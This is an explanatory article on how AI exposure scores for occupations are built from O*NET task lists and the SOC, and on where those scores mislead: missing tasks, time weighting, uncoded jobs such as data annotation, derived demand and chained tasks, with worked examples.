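# What occupational taxonomies miss when measuring AI exposure

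## How is an occupation's AI exposure score calculated?

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers calculate these scores for hundreds of occupations, then combine them with employment figures to estimate how many people hold jobs that AI might change. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on frameworks of this kind.

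Researchers usually start with a list of occupations and tasks and ask a person or an AI model to judge each entry. Most take the list from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data in some way. A task that is missing from the database cannot count towards a score built on it.

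### The official lists

An occupational taxonomy is an official system that sorts jobs into named occupations. The American one is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies use whenever they collect or publish figures on workers by occupation. According to the government's catalogue entry for the *Standard Occupational Classification*, the system places every worker in one of 867 detailed occupations. These are grouped by similar duties into 459 broad occupations, then 98 minor groups, then 23 major groups.

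The SOC names and defines occupations. O*NET describes the work in more detail, including tasks, skills, abilities and working conditions, and splits some SOC occupations into finer specialties. O*NET 30.2, which Mouchel and colleagues used, covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Each pair links one task statement to one occupation, and the same statement can appear under several occupations. For example, kindergarten teachers and elementary school teachers share a task about involving parent volunteers in children's activities. O*NET 31.0, which *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) dates to August 2026, has 18,838 task statements.

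Analysts write O*NET's task statements. An O*NET procedural report describes how they research an occupation, mainly on the internet, and then revise old tasks or draft new ones. It presents this as quicker and cheaper than surveying workers directly. Workers later rate the listed tasks in surveys. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) explains that respondents can also write in tasks they think are missing. If analysts turn a suggestion into a new task, respondents to later surveys rate its relevance, importance and frequency.

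O*NET surveys people by two routes. In a filing to the Office of Management and Budget, O*NET (2024) reported that it had covered about 75% of occupations through employers. For this route, its contractor draws businesses from a commercial register of roughly 18 million establishments, asks a contact at each business which occupations it employs, and samples workers from a staff list the contact supplies. Each sampled worker completes a short task inventory for the occupation and one of three longer questionnaires.

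The programme has relied on occupation experts for the other 25%, using them where an occupation is small, new or hard to reach. These experts have at least a year in the occupation and five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and the contractor finds them mostly through professional associations. Response rates among employers and workers have been falling, and O*NET estimated that the experts' share could rise to 40% by February 2027.

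O*NET's samples are small. Its sampling plan treats an occupation as complete once 15 usable copies of each of the three questionnaires have come back. When O*NET reaches workers through their employers, that means at least 45 people, all of whom answer the same task questions. The plan also requires coverage of only half of an occupation's workers, in the industries and business sizes where the occupation is most common. To test that minimum, programme staff took 18 occupations with at least 80% coverage, reduced the data to 50% coverage, and found no systematic difference in the answers. But the test compares one set of industries with another, and it has little bearing on people who are on no employer's staff list. O*NET acknowledges that the self-employed are harder to cover, although its register includes many businesses they run.

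O*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance rating is 3.0 or more. All other tasks are supplemental. For example, consulting clients about what a survey needs is a core task for survey researchers, based on the answers of 26 experts.

### The 2023 method, step by step

The most widely cited exposure estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and takes its tasks from an earlier O*NET release with 19,265 task statements. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

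Eloundou and colleagues ask raters to imagine a worker of average expertise who has an ordinary computer and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The rater judges whether the model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They wanted a threshold that raters could easily apply, and they set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

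Each task then gets a label:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse. Repairing faulty equipment is E0, and so is any task that needs a great deal of contact in person.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time. Translating a text, editing it and writing code to instructions all qualify.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone falls short, but someone could build a tool on top of it that halves the time. Searching an organisation's own documents is an example. The raters' guide also puts an allergist's prescriptions here, since a model can suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription while a human still has to decide.

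Raters had a further label, E3, for tasks that depend on handling images. The analysis folds it into E2.

Both people and GPT-4 rated exposure. The people mostly rated O*NET's "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks and which several occupations can share, and the researchers then applied each activity's label to its tasks. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities themselves, and contractors with experience reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest, along with some individual tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every pair of task and occupation, using a version of the instructions that the researchers had adjusted to bring its ratings closer to the human ones.

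The human and GPT-4 labels matched 80.8% of the time on whether a task is E1, not far above the roughly 75% expected if both had assigned the label at random at the same rates. Humans labeled about 15% of tasks E1, and GPT-4 about 14%. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 were counted together, which suggests that it is easier to agree on whether AI could help at all than on whether a chatbot alone would be enough.

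The next step turns the labels into numbers. Eloundou and colleagues use three versions, named after Greek letters, in which E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of an occupation's tasks that carry each label:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha counts only tasks a chatbot can do unaided, and zeta also counts every task that added software might make possible. Beta, the paper's default, gives half weight to tasks that need such software. No data can show whether half is the right weight. Mouchel and colleagues keep the half weight for comparability but describe it as a decision about how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

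In their main occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues give a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one, and the weights within an occupation add up to one. But their list of the most exposed occupations, their breakdown by level of job preparation and their chart of exposure across the economy all weight tasks equally. For one set of equally weighted results, they report that switching to the core and supplemental weights makes no meaningful difference. They also tried O*NET's importance ratings as weights and again saw little change overall, though they concede that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

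### A worked example

Take an invented occupation with ten equally weighted tasks. Raters label four of them E1, three E2 and three E0.

| Label | Number of tasks | Credit per task in alpha | Credit per task in beta | Credit per task in zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation's score | 10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The beta score is (4 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.55. If a score above 0.5 counts as high exposure, this occupation qualifies under beta and zeta but not under alpha.

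Task weights can also change the result. Suppose the four E1 tasks are supplemental and the other six are core, so the six count double. The total weight is then 16, and beta falls to (4 + 3 × 2 × 0.5) ÷ 16, or about 0.44. This puts the occupation below the threshold even though the task labels haven't changed.

### From occupations to workers

Researchers combine the scores with employment figures to estimate how many workers are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues matched figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to O*NET using a crosswalk, a table that links the categories of one classification to those of another. Each occupation then counts in proportion to the number of people in it. If the invented occupation employs 100,000 people, all 100,000 count as workers with more than half of their tasks exposed, regardless of which tasks each person does.

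Matching exposure scores to employment data loses precision because O*NET is more detailed than most employment data. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, for example, combines working-condition ratings for 911 O*NET occupations into 786 SOC occupations, and averages the published exposure scores within SOC codes in the same way. For the ratings, every specialty within a code gets equal weight, because no employment figures exist at the finer level. Two specialties with exposure scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have a plain average of 0.5, but if nine out of ten workers belong to the first specialty, the average worker's score is 0.74.

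### The headline result and its date

Using beta, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most widely cited estimate of its kind.

The phrase "half of their tasks" is imprecise because beta gives each E2 task half credit instead of measuring a simple share of tasks. An occupation with only E2 tasks would score exactly 0.50. The result also depends heavily on how much credit E2 receives. On the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% did when all possible added software counted in full. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, shows a similar spread among jobs, from 1.8% with simple interfaces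 to just over 46% with current and likely future software.

These figures date from the time of GPT-4, and the raters' instructions describe a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it. Summarising a long report or looking up a current fact therefore counted as E2, a task that needs extra software. Chatbots now do both. When Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the labels in 2026, they assumed a system that browses the web and works in ordinary office programs, so a task that depended only on those functions would move from half credit to full. They point out that researchers were still using the 2023 scores in employment studies that year.

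### Exposure is not job loss

A high exposure score does not predict job losses. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, without distinguishing between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. The test covers time saved on a task but not what an employer does with that time, which might be to cut staff, get more work out of the same people, or lower prices and sell more. Lower prices can even raise employment if customers respond by buying much more, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research. They also stress that exposure measures capture whether automating a task is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it comes. They consider it still unclear whether exposure is good or bad for the workers concerned.

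### An index built on abilities

Not every score starts from tasks. The main alternative, from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, starts from 52 human abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. A crowd-sourced survey rated how closely each ability relates to each of ten AI applications, among them image recognition, translation and language modelling. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

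score = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

Here L is the prevalence of the ability in the occupation and I is its importance, both from O*NET. To focus on chatbots, Felten and colleagues kept only the language-modelling ratings and set the other nine to zero. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the original ones, so the overall ranking of occupations barely changed, but telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors in first place.

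The two methods measure different things. A beta of 0.55 can be interpreted, loosely, in terms of tasks and hours, whereas the Felten index scores occupations relative to one another and doesn't estimate the share of work that AI could speed up. The index is also explicitly neutral on whether AI would help workers or do their work, such as by giving a telemarketer useful prompts during a call or by making the call itself. Both methods find higher exposure in better-paid occupations, but their results otherwise overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their human-rated scores with several earlier measures at once, the Felten index had no statistically significant relation to those scores.

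The ability-based method does not use the task list, but it still relies on O*NET for the same occupations and for ability ratings. Trained analysts make these ratings because the O*NET programme considers abilities too abstract for workers to rate.

### Three places where error enters

An incomplete task list can distort an exposure score. The invented occupation has a beta of 0.55 based on ten tasks. If its workers also do two hands-on tasks that O*NET does not record, each with the same weight as the other ten, beta should be 5.5 ÷ 12, or 0.46, and the occupation no longer counts as having more than half of its tasks exposed. If a chatbot could do the two missing tasks, beta would instead rise to 0.63. This is coverage error, which occurs when tasks or workers are missing from the data, and its direction depends on what is missing. Eloundou and colleagues raise a more basic concern about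 their own method, which is that it is unclear how far an occupation can be broken down into tasks at all. They add that the method may systematically omit skills that competent workers use but nobody has written down.

The second source of error is the rating error, a misjudgement about a task that is in the data. If one of the four E1 tasks belongs in E0, for example, the correct beta is 0.45. The 2023 method made some rating errors likely because the human raters mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. The activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes a customer's cheque across a counter and an online merchant who e-mails a confirmation, and a single label cannot be right for both. Replacing the humans with newer AI models has not solved the problem. Lund and colleagues report that three models from 2026, applying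 the 2023 instructions, gave average exposure scores that differed 3.6-fold.

The third place is the count of workers, which changes how many people the 0.55 score applies to but not the score itself. The employment data behind the 2023 estimates primarily cover workers who are documented, not self-employed, and in the formal economy. Suppose 25,000 freelancers do the invented occupation's work alongside its 100,000 employees. A payroll-based count then misses one in five workers. Adding the freelancers at 0.55 would correct the total only if they did the same mix of tasks as employees, and a task list drawn up mainly with employers' help gives little evidence of whether they do.

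## Which tasks are missing from the official lists?

Researchers can look for missing tasks by asking workers what they do all day and comparing the answers with O*NET. Wang, Haupt and colleagues did this for six occupations in their 2026 working paper, *TaskNet*, and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET.

### What the interviews found

Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that an interview system collected accounts of everyday work from 132 people, who listed 2,726 tasks, or about 21 each. The system put these reports into a standard form, and the researchers condensed them into 202 task statements. The researchers say analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202, although Nordqvist points out that this does not put the statements into the public database. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated the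 statements for relevance and importance. They gave 7,923 ratings, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026).

Of the 202 TaskNet statements, 79 had no counterpart among the 118 tasks that O*NET 31.0 lists for the six occupations, and another 58 refined an existing description. TaskNet also has gaps. EconoTimes reports that it matched 75% of the O*NET tasks, which leaves about 30 that no TaskNet statement covers. Some of these may be out of date, and others may be real tasks that never came up because the team interviewed only about 22 people per occupation.

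The figure of 79 is hard to interpret by itself because TaskNet divides work more finely than O*NET, with about 34 statements per occupation against 20. A better measure is the share of tasks each list misses when checked against worker interviews that were not used to build the lists. O*NET missed 21% of the tasks these workers reported, and TaskNet missed 11%.

This test somewhat favours TaskNet, because a longer list almost automatically covers more and because the test reports, like TaskNet's source material, were workers' own accounts. The gap was much smaller against employers' job postings, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the listed activities and O*NET matched 70.2%. But job postings are also incomplete, since employers have little reason to advertise all the routine checking and following up a job involves. The worker accounts suggest that O*NET misses about a fifth of what people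 in these six occupations say they do. Nordqvist notes that other occupations may not have the same gap.

Some of the missing tasks are in software and law. EconoTimes reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI models, attributed five new or changed tasks to AI adoption in a research post. Software engineers now design prompts and evaluate AI systems, and people in legal work review AI-generated material. Even if all five are among the 79 missing tasks, most of the gaps seem to have some other cause.

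### How missing tasks change a score

When the researchers used the fuller lists to estimate AI exposure, the estimates moved both up and down. Nordqvist and EconoTimes report the directions but not the sizes. Simple arithmetic, though, shows how far a gap can move a score. Suppose a list leaves out a share m of an occupation's tasks, all equally weighted. If the listed tasks give a score of s and the missing ones would average u, then:

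correct score = (1 − m) × s + m × u

For the invented occupation, with its beta of 0.55, two missing tasks out of twelve make m about 0.17. The formula gives the same corrected scores as before, 0.46 if both tasks are E0 and 0.63 if both are E1. If both are E2, beta falls only to 0.54. An omission therefore distorts the score only when the missing tasks differ in exposure from the listed ones, and never by more than m.

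If O*NET missed 21% of this occupation's tasks, the correct beta could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.64. If it missed 11%, the correct beta could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.60. Both ranges include 0.5, so even the more complete list would not show whether the occupation has high exposure.

The TaskNet corrections raised some scores and lowered others, so no single adjustment would fix the published scores. The errors partly cancel in an average across the whole workforce, but they still distort the ranking of occupations, which most readers use to see who is affected.

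The 58 refined descriptions can also change scores, because raters judge a task by its wording. "Review documents" might get an E1 label, while "check a contract against what the client agreed in a meeting" might not. In that case, the old list included the task, but its vague wording caused a rating error.

### Why the lists fall behind

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, give two reasons to look beyond O*NET: its data are updated infrequently and rest on small survey samples. The Department of Labor updates the database every quarter, but a new release does not renew every task. Each task statement has its own date, number of respondents and source, so one release can contain both recent and much older entries.

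One likely reason TaskNet found tasks missing from O*NET is that TaskNet's statements begin with workers' own descriptions instead of an analyst's draft. Someone filling in a long O*NET form may well skip the space for missing tasks, whereas an interviewee has to describe the job from scratch. Sample size probably matters less, because TaskNet averaged 22 interviews and 53 raters per occupation, not far above O*NET's minimum of 45 workers.

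A list of about 20 task statements also tends to keep an occupation's main output and lose the work around it. Nordqvist's example is a software developer who discusses requirements, reviews code, investigates a failure and explains decisions to colleagues. A short description could easily reduce this to writing software. The coordination, checking and repair it leaves out may differ greatly in exposure. For instance, a chatbot can review code, but it is less obvious that it can settle a disagreement about what the client wanted.

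The work also changes while the job title stays the same. Many weavers kept their jobs after power looms arrived, but they spent more of their time fixing machines and coordinating several looms at once. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study by the economist David Autor and colleagues, which found that the shift away from routine tasks in the United States between 1960 and 1998 occurred overwhelmingly within occupations and industries. An old task list can therefore be out of date even when the job's title and employment figures look stable.

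This problem is worse in fields that change quickly. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, Ho proposes an O*NET-style way to track the automation of AI research. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that new technologies also create jobs that standard labour data capture poorly. Some of these jobs have no occupation code.

Job postings are a faster source than surveys, but they don't automatically reveal new tasks. Meisenbacher and colleagues built TaskMatch, a tool that uses a small language model to pick out the sentences in a job advert that describe tasks, then looks for O*NET task statements with a similar meaning. This can show which listed tasks employers are asking for now. But a task that O*NET has never recorded has no statement to match, so someone would have to collect the unmatched sentences and work out what they describe.

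Researchers sometimes lose more tasks when they process the data. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of AI agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, weights tasks by their O*NET importance ratings, so it excludes every task without a valid rating. This cut the list from 18,797 tasks to 17,951. The study also drops O*NET's finer specialties when it calculates occupation scores, so that its occupations match those in wage data and other exposure measures.

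### How much time does each task take?

Even a complete list would need weights, because tasks take very different amounts of time. The 2023 method's weights do not measure hours. Suppose that in the invented occupation the four E1 tasks together take 20% of working hours, and the three E2 tasks together take another 20%. The time-weighted score is then 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.30. With the same tasks and labels, the score drops from 0.55 to 0.30, a much bigger change than the two missing tasks could cause.

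O*NET asks workers how often they do a task, but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, turn the frequency answers into task shares, which estimate how an occupation's labour divides among its tasks. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the share of workers who never do the task, and the share who choose each of O*NET's seven frequency categories.
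2. Convert each category into a number of times per year. "Yearly or less" becomes 1, and the next categories become 4, 24, 104, 260 (daily), 780 and 2,080 (hourly or more). Averaging over all workers, with zero for those who never do the task, gives n.
3. Divide n by the total for all the occupation's tasks, so that the shares sum to one.

task share = n ÷ (sum of n over all tasks in the occupation)

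For example, if 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily and half at a frequency counted as 24 times a year, then n is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 24), or about 114. An occupation's exposure score is the sum of each task's share multiplied by its exposure credit.

These shares measure time only if every task takes equally long each time a worker does it. With an average duration d for each task, the true time share would be:

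time share = (n × d) ÷ (sum of n × d over all tasks in the occupation)

Bouquet and Sheffi set duration, d, to 1 for every task because O*NET has no data on it. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to "deep work" that people do rarely but for long stretches. The effect can be large. If a job consisted of a ten-minute task done 260 times a year and a four-hour task done 104 times, the short task would make up 71% of occurrences but only 9% of hours.

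Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by making all non-routine tasks last longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks took twice as long, the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. At five times as long, they explained 56%. Bouquet and Sheffi argue that frequency dominates because it ranges from 1 to 2,080 times a year, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. But the test gives every non-routine task the same multiplier, and real durations vary more, since a phone call can take five minutes and a data analysis can take a whole day.

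Converting the survey answers into yearly counts involves some guesswork too. If the conversion assumes people work 365 days a year, the original shares explain only 67% of the variation, although the ranking of tasks stays much the same. A third conversion, which shrinks the ratio between the highest and lowest frequencies from 2,080 to 100, made little difference.

The resulting shares are far from equal. On average, an occupation's three largest tasks account for 31% of its labour and its five largest for 46%, while the median task accounts for 2.1%. A count of missing tasks is therefore an imperfect guide to the error, since omitting one of the largest tasks could distort the score more than omitting several small ones. In the formula for the corrected score, m should ideally be the share of working time that the list leaves out.

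Bouquet and Sheffi also combined their task shares with the GPT-4 exposure labels from 2023 and with US employment and earnings data for 2024:

| Exposure label | Share of labour | Share of total pay |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| E1, chatbot alone | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| E2, added software | 42.0% | 51.2% |

Under beta, which counts E2 tasks at half weight, exposure is about 36% of labour and 41% of pay. The pay share is higher because E2 tasks are more common in well-paid jobs, while most E0 labour is manual. The pay figures split each occupation's earnings according to its task shares, so they do not show what employers pay for any particular task.

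Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to estimate the missing durations. They ask a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and repeat this for many pairs of tasks within an occupation. They then calculate durations that fit both these rankings and the frequency data, so that the tasks add up to a typical working day. Asking a model to compare tasks is easier to defend than asking it for hours, but the ranking still comes from a model, and a ranking alone doesn't determine exact durations. To check the estimates, the researchers examine the range of possible solutions and collect data from workers in several occupations.

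Weighting tasks by working time can lower an occupation's measured exposure. Under the core and supplemental weights, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, including writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that the exposed tasks take only 16% of the therapists' working time.

The same correction lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones, where research, analysis and writing fill much of the day. It also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, and tends to swap clerical jobs for analytical ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recalculated the list used for comparison with newer labeling instructions, so that list differs somewhat from the 2023 original.

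Weighting tasks by time reduces how many tasks and occupations a study can cover. O*NET collects frequency and relevance ratings for only about 12,500 of its roughly 18,000 tasks, and after quality checks Bouquet and Sheffi could use 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limited their method to the 876 occupations with all the necessary data.

Neither method can correct for a task that O*NET leaves out. Both divide all of a worker's labour among the listed tasks, so they count hours spent on an unlisted task as hours spent on the listed ones. If the invented occupation's workers spend a fifth of their hours on unlisted physical tasks, and the listed tasks keep their relative shares, the score of 0.30 should be 0.24.

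### The case for O*NET

O*NET's biggest advantage is breadth. Version 30.2 describes 923 occupations in a common format, whereas TaskNet covers six. At TaskNet's average of 22 interviews and 53 raters per occupation, covering all 923 would take about 20,000 interviews and 49,000 raters. Automated interviewing could make this cheaper, but someone would still have to find the workers, and Nordqvist cautions that the accuracy of AI-assisted descriptions needs continuing evaluation. If only six occupations had detailed new lists, differences in exposure between them and the rest could also come from the lists rather than the work.

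The O*NET database's weaknesses are easier to find because it is public. Anyone can look up how many workers responded about a task and when O*NET last updated it. Both sets of time weights depend on O*NET's published frequency answers, and TaskNet relied on O*NET's lists as a benchmark. Surveys of how workers use AI can add information about adoption, but researchers still need a common description of tasks to compare occupations.

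People from the O*NET programme have also worked on the gaps in its task lists. O*NET Center analysts reviewed the TaskNet statements, and Phil Lewis, one of the paper's six authors, co-wrote the programme's own review of AI exposure methods. That review, by Putka and colleagues, makes recommendations for a set of official AI impact indices within O*NET. Any index built on the current task lists would have the same gaps, unless the programme filled them first.

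## Which supporting roles are overlooked when production changes?

Longer task lists would still leave two kinds of workers poorly measured. Data annotators and some other workers have no occupation of their own in the official system, and so no task list to extend. Drivers, caterers and set builders have listed occupations, but their work depends on productions that AI may change, and exposure scores do not measure that dependence. Many of these workers hold auxiliary roles, meaning paid work that supports a production process without making its main output.

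### Workers without their own occupation

Data annotators label the text, images and other material that developers use to train AI models. People in related jobs write sample answers or check model outputs. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, although every model in an exposure study relies on their labour. Companies often send this work to lower-income countries, which O*NET, a US database, does not cover. Combs (2025) reports that Oxford Economics found these workers largely unseen by the public.

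An annotator in the United States still gets an occupation code, because the SOC covers all work for pay or profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains that workers who fit no detailed occupation go into an "All Other" group, even if they do a distinct kind of work. These groups are a poor basis for exposure scores because their members may have little in common. If a group contains 9,000 people with an exposure score of 0.2 and 1,000 annotators with a score of 0.8, its average is 0.26, far below the annotators' score.

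Other annotators may be missed because coders classify them under a more skilled occupation. When a job fits two occupations, they choose the one that requires more skill, and they consider working time only if the skill levels are similar. Someone who labels medical scans four days a week and analyses the results on the fifth could therefore count as an analyst.

Brookings describes the "biomechatronics technician", who maintains the robots and automated equipment in drug factories. The job has no SOC code, so official data would count these technicians under machinery mechanics, mechanical engineers and bioengineers. Using online profiles, Brookings estimates that the number of people maintaining machines in drug manufacturing rose from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025.

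### Why new occupations get codes late

The government first issued the SOC in 1977 and revised it for 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. The 2018 revision took more than five years and added a net 27 detailed occupations. Data scientists got their own code only in that revision. Before that, they were in a catch-all category, according to Legis1's (2026) summary of the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026).

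A committee of federal agencies reviews proposals for new occupations, and the Office of Management and Budget makes the final decision. The committee asks whether the work differs enough from existing occupations and whether statisticians could still compare new figures with old ones. It also requires that either the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect data on the occupation.

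The data requirement may be the hardest for annotation to meet as an occupation. The committee sets no minimum size, but surveys have to find enough of the workers, so a small occupation concentrated in one industry can qualify when a larger one spread across the economy does not. Business surveys leave out the self-employed, so statisticians have to find them through household surveys, which collect only a brief description of each person's work. Coders usually can't contact the person again, so if a freelance annotator writes "online work", the coder has little information for classifying the job.

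The next revision is due to take effect in 2028. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) opened the process in June 2024, and the public had until August to comment. The notice asked about adding care workers, but people could propose any occupation. In September 2025 the committee was still reviewing the responses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The tentative schedule in the Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision* puts the final list of occupations in 2027 but gives no date for the committee's recommendations.

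Even if annotators get a code in 2028, employment figures will take longer. Legis1 notes that the main survey of employment by occupation collects data over a rolling three-year cycle, so a full cycle under the new codes would run until about 2030. O*NET would also have to write a task list and find people to rate it. In the meantime, O*NET's *Occupational Code Assignment (OCA)* offers a way to match an unlisted job title to an existing occupation, which gives the job a code but also another occupation's tasks.

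Some delay is useful, because constant changes would make employment trends hard to follow and some promising jobs never materialise. Brookings reports that several colleges set up courses for electric-vehicle fleet technicians, then closed or changed them when local openings did not appear. But ten years is a long time to wait for an occupation that grows as quickly as data science did.

### What new job titles add

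Job titles can reveal new work before it gets an occupation code. The Census Bureau keeps an index of titles that coders use to sort people's descriptions of their jobs into occupations, and it adds a title once enough workers report it. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses these additions to identify new work. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000, and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

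Earlier researchers estimated how many people did new work from the share of job titles that were new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they assumed 5% of its workers did new work. But a new title may at first describe only a handful of people. Autor and colleagues instead matched workers' own job descriptions to the index, using the 1940 and 1950 censuses and a large annual survey from 2011 to 2023.

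One study found that people in new work were younger and more educated than others in the same detailed occupation and industry. They also earned more, although the premium shrank as more people learned the skills. A single exposure score for an occupation can therefore cover quite different workers. These findings may not apply to annotators, because the study only covers job titles that enough people had reported for the Census Bureau to list in its index. Annotation might pay much worse than the new work listed there.

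### Derived demand

A worker whose occupation has a code, a complete task list and an accurate exposure score can still lose work because of AI. This can happen through derived demand, which is demand for one kind of work that arises from another activity.

A hypothetical driver who moves crews and equipment has an exposure score of zero because language models can't drive a van. But 30% of the driver's paid hours come from advertising shoots. If advertisers start using generated video and hold 40% fewer shoots, the driver loses 12% of all paid hours (0.30 × 0.40).

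The general formula is:

fall in hours = sum over all processes of (h × f)

Here h is the share of the worker's hours that comes from a process, and f is the proportional fall in that process, which is negative if the process grows. Suppose another 20% of the driver's hours come from conferences, and conferences grow by 10%. The driver gains back 2% of total hours, so the net loss is 10%.

The same drop in shoots affects other invented crew members differently:

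| Worker | Share of hours from shoots | Hours lost if shoots fall by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer | 10% | 4% |
| Driver | 30% | 12% |
| Make-up artist | 60% | 24% |
| Set builder | 90% | 36% |

All four might have exposure scores near zero, so the scores would not show that the set builder stands to lose nine times as much work as the caterer.

The 12% figure depends on every shoot needing the same amount of driving and the driver finding no other work. If the cancelled shoots were mostly at distant locations and needed 1.5 times the average driving, the loss would be 18%. A 12% drop across all drivers could also mean either that everyone works slightly less or that about one driver in eight loses all their work.

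O*NET does not record which processes a worker's hours depend on. Brookings suggests starting with the government's input-output tables, which track what industries buy from one another. These tables could show how much advertising firms spend on transport, but not how much of that is for shoots. Employment data by industry can also hide this dependence. In the 1990s, according to Legis1, some American manufacturers moved factory jobs to staffing firms. Statisticians then counted those workers under employment services, which made the job losses in manufacturing harder to see.

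### Why AI can spread to neighbouring steps

Exposure scores treat each task separately, but employers may hand several tasks to AI together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can make sense even when AI is bad at one of them.

Their model treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or can prompt an AI system and check the result. If the AI fails, the person tries again. With a checking time of V and a success rate of q, the expected time is V ÷ q. The firm can also let the AI work through several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, and have a person check only the final result:

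expected time for a chain = V for the last step ÷ (product of q for every step in the chain)

For example, a data scientist might choose a business question and have AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report. The data scientist would then check the report and present it, but would no longer spend separate time on the data search or the analysis.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three steps:

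| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI success rate | Cheapest option for the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | With AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest option for each step separately gives a total time of 35.4. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. Most of the saving comes from step 1, which AI does reliably but which takes a long time to check. Giving step 2 to a person would break the chain and add back the time spent on step 1. The firm therefore gives step 2 to AI, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time and a person would do it faster. A rater who looked at step 2 alone would see no time saved and label it E0.

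The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two steps that suit AI fairly well alternate with two that don't, and the firm does all four by hand at a cost of 28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the cost falls to about 24. An exposure score would be the same in both cases because it counts tasks regardless of their order.

These results depend on a final check that catches errors from every earlier step. The basic model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues say the logic still holds with some extra checking, provided the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. In work where an early mistake is hard to spot in the finished product, a person may have to check each stage, which would remove most of the advantage.

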